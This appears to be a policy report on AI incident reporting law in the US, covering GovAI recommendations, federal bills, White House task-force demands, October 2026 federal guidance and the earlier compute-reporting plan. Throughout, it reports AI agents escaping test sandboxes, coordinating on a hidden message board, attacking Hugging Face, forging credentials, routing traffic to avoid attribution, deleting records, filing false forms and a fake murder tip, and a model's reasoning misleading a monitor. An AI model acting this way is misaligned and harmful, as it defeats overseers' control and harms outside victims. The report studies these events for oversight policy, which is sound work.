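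New York's dropped text would probably have required a report within 72 hours, by July 23. OpenAI had already disclosed the incident publicly by then, so the report would have given state officials little warning, though perhaps more detail.

The dropped text could have had more effect on the earlier events. OpenAI's controls had already failed when it opened its security incident on July 5. If that failure had counted as evidence of increased risk, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before agents ran code at Hugging Face. But staff on July 5 could have concluded in good faith that a crashed internal system posed no risk of critical harm, and three days would have given a state office little time to step in. The requirement would more likely have helped inside the company, because whoever had to write the report might have asked other teams what they had seen and learned about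 the agents from May.

### Reporting near misses and internal incidents

GovAI's brief recommends seven changes to reporting rules. One, a safe harbor that protects companies when they report early, concerns their incentive to be candid. The other six concern which incidents companies must report and what happens afterwards.

GovAI would make companies report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The breaches of 2026 make a strong case for both changes. A rule that applied only after a model's public release would have missed nearly all of them. The message board at OpenAI first appeared during a training run in May, and the Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's breaches came from evaluations. In a milder case, Mythos 5 got around a fee to query a state agency's database while a researcher at Anthropic was using it internally.

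The main objection to near-miss reporting is overload. When Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review. That review found the four known breaches and nothing else as serious. If "near miss" meant anything an automated filter flags, one company could overwhelm an authority in a week.

A narrower trigger would avoid this. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a report were required only when an agent got past the outer boundary of its test environment, the unauthorized internet access in May would have qualified, but an agent only probing its tools would not. This rule would still miss useful information about agents that try to get out and fail. Wei and Heim, who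 studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discuss voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds, and failed attempts would suit a voluntary channel.

Reports on internal incidents also raise a security objection, because they could reveal what an unreleased model can do. OpenAI's own publication suggests that this problem is manageable. The company called its research model "Internal Model 1", described what the model did and compared its scale to that of a released model, without giving its design. Reporting should also add little work, since a company whose agents have escaped has to investigate anyway.

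### Independent investigations

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on an outside assessment of the models' behavior. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hundreds of agents working together suggests a problem in how OpenAI trains or supervises them, whereas one misbehaving agent might be a fluke.

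GovAI wants to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. METR and Redwood examined the models' behavior, while the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on what the agents had done in its own and others' networks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed after both reports came out.

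Anthropic's revisions to its own account are a better argument for outside scrutiny than any general worry about bias. In July it described its breaches as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behavior, largely because the models had written that they thought everything was a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after finding that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real. It also admitted that it should not have relied on the models' writing to make such strong claims about their beliefs. The later account adds that the model that reached the database had deleted records. The July description of that breach had mentioned only copied credentials and access to the data.

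Anthropic made these corrections itself, so a company can investigate honestly without being forced to. But a state office that received the July version as a final report would have recorded the wrong explanation. Anthropic found its fourth breach only because it was preparing material for an outsider.

Investigations are expensive, and few organizations can do them. Anthropic's first agreement with METR ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and covered four incidents. No state could afford that for every escaped agent, so the threshold for "sufficiently serious" matters. A breach of someone else's systems by a model acting without instructions seems a sensible minimum, which would exclude the visa forms.

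Security is a smaller obstacle to compulsory investigation than it looks. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it, while the public gets much less. A compulsory system could do the same, with full access for the investigator and a redacted report for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own investigators, so a compulsory system would have to settle who makes that choice.

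### Tracing agents and keeping evidence

GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to tell which company's agent did something. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. A victim without Hugging Face's resources might never have found out whose agents were responsible.

One approach would be to label agents' internet traffic, but an agent that has escaped its controls may not keep the label. Developers could instead keep a record of every network address their test systems use, and an authority or a victim could ask them to check a suspicious address against it. This would cost little, though it wouldn't catch agents that operate from someone else's machines. In the Hugging Face attack, agents relayed their traffic through an account on another service, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement. A confidential lookup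 would avoid the security risk of a public list, which attackers could use to find a developer's test systems.

A record of addresses is useful only if the company still has it when someone asks for it. GovAI recommends that the rules specify what data developers must preserve. In July, for example, OpenAI's staff cleared the message board when they rebuilt the internal system that the agents had crashed. OpenAI could still quote a message from May 12 in its August report, so other records survived, but it had no duty to keep them.

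Deciding how long to keep records is harder. Anthropic found the first 19 visa applications about 13 months after the model submitted them, so a one-year limit could have erased the evidence. Storing hundreds of millions of transcripts for several years costs little compared with training. Theft is a greater danger, because transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attacks and real passwords, and a complete archive would attract the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Developers could keep network logs longer and encrypt or delete the most dangerous transcripts sooner, unless an investigation needs them.

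### Checking that repairs work

Finally, GovAI wants developers to plan how to fix what failed, with someone to check that they carry out the plans and a way to share the lessons across the industry. After the crash in July, OpenAI's security team closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system. OpenAI records the rebuild as complete on July 8, the same day its agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. An accurate report of these repairs would have led the official who read it to the wrong conclusion.

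Anthropic recreated the situation that led Mythos 5 to publish its malicious package, to test whether newer models behave better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the setup makes these figures uncertain. It also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the original Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An authority can learn much more from results like these than from a statement that the company has improved its training.

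Checking such results takes technical staff, so Cal OES and New York's DIGIT would struggle to do it soon. They could start by requiring the developer to rerun the failed test and send in the result, which costs the state almost nothing. Because the developer would design the rerun, it would need to describe the setup in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether it was a fair repeat.

Sharing lessons seems the least expensive of GovAI's proposals and may be the most effective. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three breaches that nobody there had suspected. The security objection is mainly about timing, because details of a flaw could help attackers until it is repaired. OpenAI told the maker of the faulty software first, and an authority could privately warn other developers while the flaw is being repaired.

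As GovAI words them, none of the seven recommendations requires developers to search for incidents that nobody has noticed. Such a duty would directly address the longest delays, but the work involved would depend on how widely a company had to search. The Next Web points out that few developers could scan 481 million transcripts. The duty could begin with tests in which the developer has reduced a model's safeguards, and require a check within days of each test for signs that an agent reached the internet. All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in tests of that kind.

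## Federal incident reporting in the United States

No federal law requires an AI developer to tell the US government that one of its agents has escaped control. A developer has to report an escape only if it is also a reportable event of another kind, such as a cyberattack that matters to investors. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require developers to report escapes, and in October 2026 the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately. By mid-November neither effort had produced a binding rule.

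### Existing duties

A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. They must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company, according to a guide to US disclosure law by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster. The rule doesn't help much with escaped agents, because it doesn't cover privately held developers and a break-in at three other companies may not be material for a company as large as Google.

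Other federal laws require some health-care and financial companies to tell customers or regulators when personal data leaks. Cleared defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a developer that hides known security weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards, but only after learning of the misconduct.

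The broadest federal reporting duty is not yet in force. It comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Organizations in 16 sectors, including health care, energy and information technology, will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the duty would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

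These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). It then missed another target in September and sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on November 11. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) projects that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

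CIRCIA makes the organization that suffers an incident responsible for reporting it. The proposed rule exempts many small businesses, but not hospitals. Suppose the dialysis clinic from the earlier example is large enough to be covered. It would have to report that an intruder deleted its appointments, but it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. CISA's updated reporting form asks about malware, hacking techniques and insider threats. The answers could help CISA connect the attack to similar ones elsewhere, but CISA wouldn't learn from them how a developer lost control of its agent.

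A developer might also have to report under CIRCIA as an information technology company. The incident would need to jeopardize an information system or the information on it, and have a substantial effect. Agents that forged administrator credentials inside OpenAI might meet that test, but an agent that fills in a government form it was supposed to leave alone probably wouldn't.

No federal law clearly requires companies to report alarming AI behavior that harms no one. CNA points out that a company may have no clear duty to disclose such behavior in testing if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or industry-specific reporting trigger. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI staff saw an agent get onto the internet without permission, and none of these federal duties clearly required the company to disclose it.

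### Representative Moran's bill

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already proposed a law to close this gap. He introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. His office argued in a press release that the country lacked a "clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill itself contains no compute threshold, so the Secretary could designate a dangerous model that the state laws miss because it took little compute to train. But no developer would have to report anything until the Secretary acted, and a Secretary who disliked the law could set the thresholds very high.

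A designated developer would have to report:

- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators or testers, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy out weights itself
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if this could have serious implications for security or public safety
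- capabilities that could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious

The Secretary could add to the list by regulation.

Three of these categories concern what a model *can* do, so a developer could have to report the result of a test in which nothing went wrong. That goes well beyond usual incident reporting. These reports would give the government early notice of a dangerous model, perhaps months before release.

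The first category's exception for tests is also narrower than California's. The developer can leave out behavior that appeared only in a test designed to elicit it, but only if the model isn't in production use and the behavior doesn't indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack but no instructions to leave their test environment, so the exception probably wouldn't have covered their escape. If the bill had been in force and OpenAI's models had been designated, a report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due by July 27, a week after OpenAI learned of its role. The unauthorized internet access in May could have required a more useful report in early June, before the attack.

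This category has no minimum severity, however. Read literally, it could include an agent that tries a blocked tool once and gives up. The bill directs the Secretary to avoid unnecessary ambiguity and burden, so Commerce's guidelines would have to distinguish minor attempts from serious ones. Otherwise, developers would either submit many trivial reports or each set their own threshold.

The near-miss category has the opposite problem. It applies only if the harm was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and failed to happen for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. In the earlier example, an agent writes a script to leave its sandbox, and the run reaches its time limit before the script starts. This could count as a near miss if engineers set the limit to save money, but not if they set it to contain agents, because the limit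 would then be a safeguard. The developer would probably have to report the agent's attempt under the first category anyway.

### Seven days, then Congress

Moran's bill gives the developer seven days to report from when it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred. Commerce would set a shorter period for events with an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The developer must describe what happened, the suspected cause and any implications for security, as far as it knows them, and send further reports as it learns more.

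Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. If the developer traces the clinic's deletions to its agent on March 2, it must report them by March 9 at the latest. If the agent is still attacking clinics when the Secretary receives the report that day, the Secretary must inform the leaders and chairs by March 11.

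The public wouldn't see the report, because the bill exempts it from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes exceptions for responding to or preventing a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. A victim or prosecutor who obtained the same facts independently could still use them.

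So a developer can be punished for failing to report an incident, but not for what it reports. Commerce could subpoena records and staff, and fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Protecting what developers report while penalizing failures to report is a sensible way to encourage candor, but the ban on using reports to regulate may go too far. Suppose several reports revealed the same flaw in how companies contain their agents. Commerce could warn everyone, but if it ordered one developer to fix the flaw, that developer might sue, arguing that the order was regulation rather than prevention.

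According to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25 and had no cosponsors or amendments by late July. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, though Moran or a successor could reintroduce it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a rival bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill was referred to committee on July 23. The bill faces the same January deadline.

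The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It adopts California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for theft of model weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, observes that three of the four kinds therefore require no harm. It also notes that the act allows 72 hours for reporting, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal.

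The attack on Hugging Face would very likely have qualified as a loss of control. Milder cases, such as an agent that gets online for a minute before its developer stops it, are harder to judge because the bill doesn't define the term. The wording on weights is broad and could cover an employee who opens a file of weights without permission out of curiosity.

| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
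| Who must report | Developers that Commerce designates | All developers above 10^26 operations |
| Near misses | Some | Not a category |
| Dangerous capabilities | Reportable within 7 days | Large developers summarize risks from internal use every three months |
| Deadline for incidents | 7 days, or less for urgent risks | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement for imminent danger to people |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
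| Others who receive reports or notice | Congressional leaders | State attorneys general who opt in |
| Use of reports against the developer | Mostly barred | No bar in the reporting provisions |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day | $1 million per violation a day |

The FRONTIER Act is better than Moran's bill at catching an attack in progress but worse at catching the warning signs beforehand. A candid report would also carry more legal risk for a developer under the FRONTIER Act, since a copy could go to a state attorney general with the power to sue.

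### The White House's demand for disclosure

While both bills were in committee, the Trump administration began building its own reporting process. An executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov. Federal documents about "SI agents" therefore refer to today's AI agents, not hypothetical machines that surpass humans at everything.

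On October 4, days after AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the FTC's chairman and two other officials, and the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

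The Force made its first public demand after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the statement described notification as mandatory and warned that the administration wouldn't tolerate late reports. The statement didn't specify any penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was unclear how anyone would monitor compliance.

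A statement from a White House task force doesn't create a legal duty to report, because that takes a statute or an agency regulation adopted under one. The task force can still put pressure on companies through agencies that enforce other laws. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said it would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. A developer that didn't report an incident might be investigated, but it wouldn't have broken a federal incident-reporting law for AI.

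In mid-October the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sees this as a sign that reporting had become a much more concrete part of federal policy. Clayton said on October 17 that the Force was considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor also wanted the government to verify companies' safety claims independently and suggested outside auditors.

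The process was unfinished when the Force met on November 12. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but it mentions no form, deadline or penalty. The Force has until February 1, 2027, 120 days after its creation, to send Trump its recommendations.

The same meeting covered ways for banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. The White House was asking for more reports, but victims would have less protection when they shared evidence of an AI attack if Congress let the law lapse.

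### The October guidance

On October 16, one day after the Force assigned Michael his task, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The guidance contains the first detailed federal definitions of events in which an agent breaks its operator's rules.

A control incident consists of "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures", which the operator set up to limit the task or to keep it under human oversight. A control near miss is an event that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

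An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Suppose an attacker hides the command "delete all appointments" in a web page, and a booking agent reads the page and obeys. The attacker instructed the agent, so this is not primarily a control incident, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident. If the agent instead deletes the appointments on its own to make the calendar easier to manage, the action is uninstructed.

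NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An agent that hacks into a clinic's systems can cause both at once. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorized payment or moving factory equipment without permission. A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

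The word "implicit" broadens the definition. Anthropic's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms when its model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But the company almost certainly didn't intend its model to report a murder, so the tip plausibly broke an implicit limit. The word "significant" narrows the definition but is just as vague. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so each developer must decide for itself which incidents are significant.

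It can also be hard to tell quickly whether an agent acted without instructions. An investigator may have to search the agent's whole history for a hidden command, and in the meantime a company might prefer to blame an attacker. A reporting rule should therefore cover suspected control incidents and let the developer correct the classification later.

National Law Review summarizes the last three practices, which concern reporting. The developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, even if the agents used those systems only to reach others, and share timelines and transcripts with incident responders. It should make any reports the law requires, including those to CISA and the police, and then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI center and the NSA. The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Finally,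 the developer should inform the public when and where required.

Some of the other practices would make these reports much more useful. Developers should preserve the model's weights, logs and any actions their safeguards blocked, to the extent the investigation needs them. Before restarting, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. These practices are similar to the evidence and repair rules that GovAI recommended in September.

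None of this binds developers, but National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter in lawsuits and contracts. In California, SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal guidance as a substitute for the state's reporting rules. The October guidance looks like a poor candidate because its AI-specific reports are voluntary and California would need a standard at least as strict as its own.

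NIST plans more guidance on AI incidents, including an update to its main manual on incident response. According to MeriTalk, part of the guidance may cover misuse and malfunctions that aren't cyberattacks, and the plan sets no deadlines.

### Which agency should receive reports

The federal proposals differ in which agency would receive reports. A company will be more candid with some agencies than with others, and some can do little about an ongoing attack.

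Companies would probably find it easiest to disclose incidents to a standards body. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably run by NIST. NIST writes technical standards and doesn't prosecute anyone, and its AI center has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. Its staff could compare failures across companies and use the results to design better tests.

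The center is in a weak position to do this now. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this arrangement could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry, though others think it could bring the center more money and influence.

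The center's independence also affects how candidly companies report to it. In April, the White House asked the center's leader, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A company in a dispute with the White House may hesitate to give the center a detailed record of its own failures.

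Security agencies are better placed to respond. If an AI agent has entered one clinic through a flaw in widely used booking software, CISA can warn the software's other users. The NSA can examine whether a foreign government is involved. But security agencies tend to restrict access to what they know. In June the White House told NIST's center to stop publishing its model assessments, and analysts told Hindustan Times that public sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. If the lessons from an incident were kept secret, another developer might repeat the mistake.

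Because a regulator can demand missing facts and require repairs, companies have a reason to write reports with legal risk in mind. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what engineers knew and which safeguards failed is useful both to people trying to prevent another incident and to anyone suing over the one it describes. The Force's public emphasis on working with prosecutors may make companies even more cautious.

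A third bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran, would give emergency authority to a different agency. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The department includes CISA, so it could both learn about an attack and order the developer to stop it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar emergency power.

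A reasonable arrangement would be for companies to send urgent reports to CISA, with copies going automatically to NIST's center so that it can analyze them. Another office could punish companies that fail to report, but it could not use an honest report as evidence against the company that filed it. Companies should need to file only one form, so that their staff don't spend the first hours of an attack deciding which agency needs which facts. NIST's center would need more money and a duty to publish general lessons, or the copies might accumulate unused.

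### Federal preemption of state reports

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state laws on incident reporting, catastrophic-risk transparency and independent audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It describes the clause as a ban on "new substantive obligations", which could lead to disputes over whether it covers California's SB 53, which is already in force.

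The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends a single national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. State rules do differ, but only modestly so far. The three state laws define an incident in nearly the same way, but from January 2027 a developer may have to file separate reports with Cal OES, New York's DIGIT and two Illinois offices, on two different deadlines. A shared form could remove much of this work without overriding any state law.

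States might learn more about incidents under the FRONTIER Act than they do now. Its definition of an incident includes thefts of model weights that cause no injuries, which the state definitions omit, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive reports. A state with no AI law of its own could therefore learn about an escaped agent. Attorneys general who opted in could also sue developers for failing to report.

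The states could no longer improve the rules themselves. California's agencies have just recommended broader reports and a 48-hour deadline, and New York's DIGIT can ask for more information by regulation. A federal ban would block both, even if Congress then left the national rule unchanged for ten years. The reports would also go to attorneys general, who bring lawsuits, rather than directly to the emergency offices that the states chose to receive them.

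There could also be a gap in reporting at the start, because Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set up its reporting system. If the ban on state rules took effect immediately, developers might have nowhere to send a required report for up to six months. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal system is ready.

General state laws would remain in force, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance, could probably continue. Moran's bill has no general preemption clause, so state reporting duties would stay in place. But it would bar states from using against a developer any information submitted to Commerce. If a company sent the same account to Commerce and Cal OES, California would have to show that it relied on the copy sent to Cal OES.

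## The US plan for quarterly reports on training runs and computing clusters

Three years before the White House asked companies to report escaped agents, the federal government tried to learn about large AI models while companies were still planning them. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs and computing clusters. In September 2024, the department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before quarterly reporting began, and no federal rule has replaced it.

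### The 2023 order

The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. The government uses the DPA mainly to give its own contracts priority and to subsidize goods that the military needs. But the act also lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out these studies (McGinn 2025).

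According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. One was companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or intended to. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report:

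- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

The plan also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

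Until Commerce wrote its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. A cluster counted if its machines stood in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. (Another part of the order dealt with cloud providers and their foreign customers.)

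On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Under the existing regulations, companies don't have to report anything until BIS issues a survey, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) points out. BIS therefore had to identify the developers itself, and a developer unknown to it could train a very large model without being surveyed. The 2024 proposal would have required developers to identify themselves to BIS.

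### Two triggers and six months' notice

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations
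- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS had tripled the network speed specified in the 2023 order and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. The machines only had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link. Without this rule, a company could describe one huge cluster as thousands of small ones.

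Buildings connected at less than 300 gigabits per second would still have counted as separate clusters. Suppose a company had 60,000 chips in each of two such buildings, and each chip could perform 10^15 operations per second. Each building would reach 6 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the threshold. The company would not have had to report either building, though it might have been able to train one model across both with some loss of speed. It would still have had to report a large enough training run.

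Notices were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. If a company decided in March to start a large run on August 1, its April notice would have had to include the run, because that notice covered plans up to October 15. Officials would have known about the run three and a half months before training began.

The notice could be a short email. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and 7 days to respond to any request for clarification. The company in the example could have finished answering in June, while its chips were still being used for other work.

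The questions had to cover training plans, weights, security and red-teaming, as in the 2023 order, along with anything else about the model's safety or reliability or about risks to national security. This list didn't mention a cluster's location or total computing power, which the order had required companies to report. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was a minimum.

A company that had filed one notice would have had to file again in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. A known developer that filed nothing would therefore have been in violation, and officials could have noticed.

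BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of work for one employee. Even if the estimate was several times too low, the cost would have been trivial for a company that could afford 100,000 chips.

The public would have seen almost nothing from the quarterly reports. The DPA bars the government from publishing confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. The proposal also included no annual summary like those California and New York require for incidents.

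### A month of training on 100,000 chips

The two thresholds fit together. If each of 100,000 chips has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the cluster's theoretical maximum is:

100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second

(The proposal required a figure *greater* than 10^20, so strictly the owner could avoid reporting by removing one chip.) At 40% utilization this is the cluster from the earlier examples, which performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations takes:

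10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

So the cluster threshold covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month. A smaller cluster, with 10,000 of the same chips, could also train one, but it would take about nine and a half months. The training threshold would cover that run, but officials would have no cluster report to compare it with.

The cluster threshold was useless for biological models. At the same speed and utilization, 100 chips perform 10^23 operations in 29 days, and many universities and small companies can rent 100 chips. BIS left these models to a separate survey.

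Numerical precision complicates the count. A chip can store each number in 16 bits, for example, or in a rougher form with 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers take less time to process, and many AI chips roughly double their peak speed each time the number of bits halves. The proposal counted integer and floating-point operations alike and didn't specify a precision. If the 10^15 figure is for 16-bit numbers, the example changes like this:

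| Precision | Peak speed per chip | Chips needed to reach 10^20 | Time for 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips at 40% utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 10^15 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | 14 days |
| 4-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 7 days |

A company with 60,000 chips would be below the threshold if their speed were measured with 16-bit numbers, but above it with 8-bit numbers. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the higher figure, but the maximum had to be "for AI training", so the company could argue that it only trained with 16-bit numbers. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, and it excluded sparsity, a technique that can double chips' advertised speed by skipping zeros.

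Precision affects the training threshold differently. Training a given model on given data takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations at any precision, so switching to 8 bits doesn't reduce the count, but the run can finish in half the time. This makes it easier to complete a run before the quarterly report is due. Suppose a company decides on April 20 to start a run on May 1 that ends on May 30. The first notice isn't due until July 15, more than six weeks after the run ends, and BIS could then wait another 30 days for answers. At 8 bits, the same run would take half as long, and the cluster could complete six of them between one notice and the next.

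The July notice might not even have had to mention the finished run. BIS's explanation of the proposal covered activity during the past quarter, but the draft regulation described the notice only as identifying activities planned for the next six months.

The six-month look-ahead would have covered most very large runs, because a company has to reserve the machines well in advance. Quarterly reports are much less useful for tracking events during a run. After OpenAI's staff saw an agent get online in May 2026, for example, the next regular notice under the proposed rule would have been due on July 15, four days after agents reached Hugging Face's servers. Officials could have learned from a compute report that OpenAI was training a large model, but they would have heard about the escape in time only if a separate rule had required OpenAI to report incidents.

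### The revocation, and a statute about to expire

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS doesn't appear to have finalized the rule before then, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as a proposal.

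The revocation didn't affect the DPA's confidentiality rule, so the answers to the January 2024 survey are still protected, but they are of little use now. BIS said in 2024 that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold, so the survey mostly recorded plans, which were nearly three years old by late 2026.

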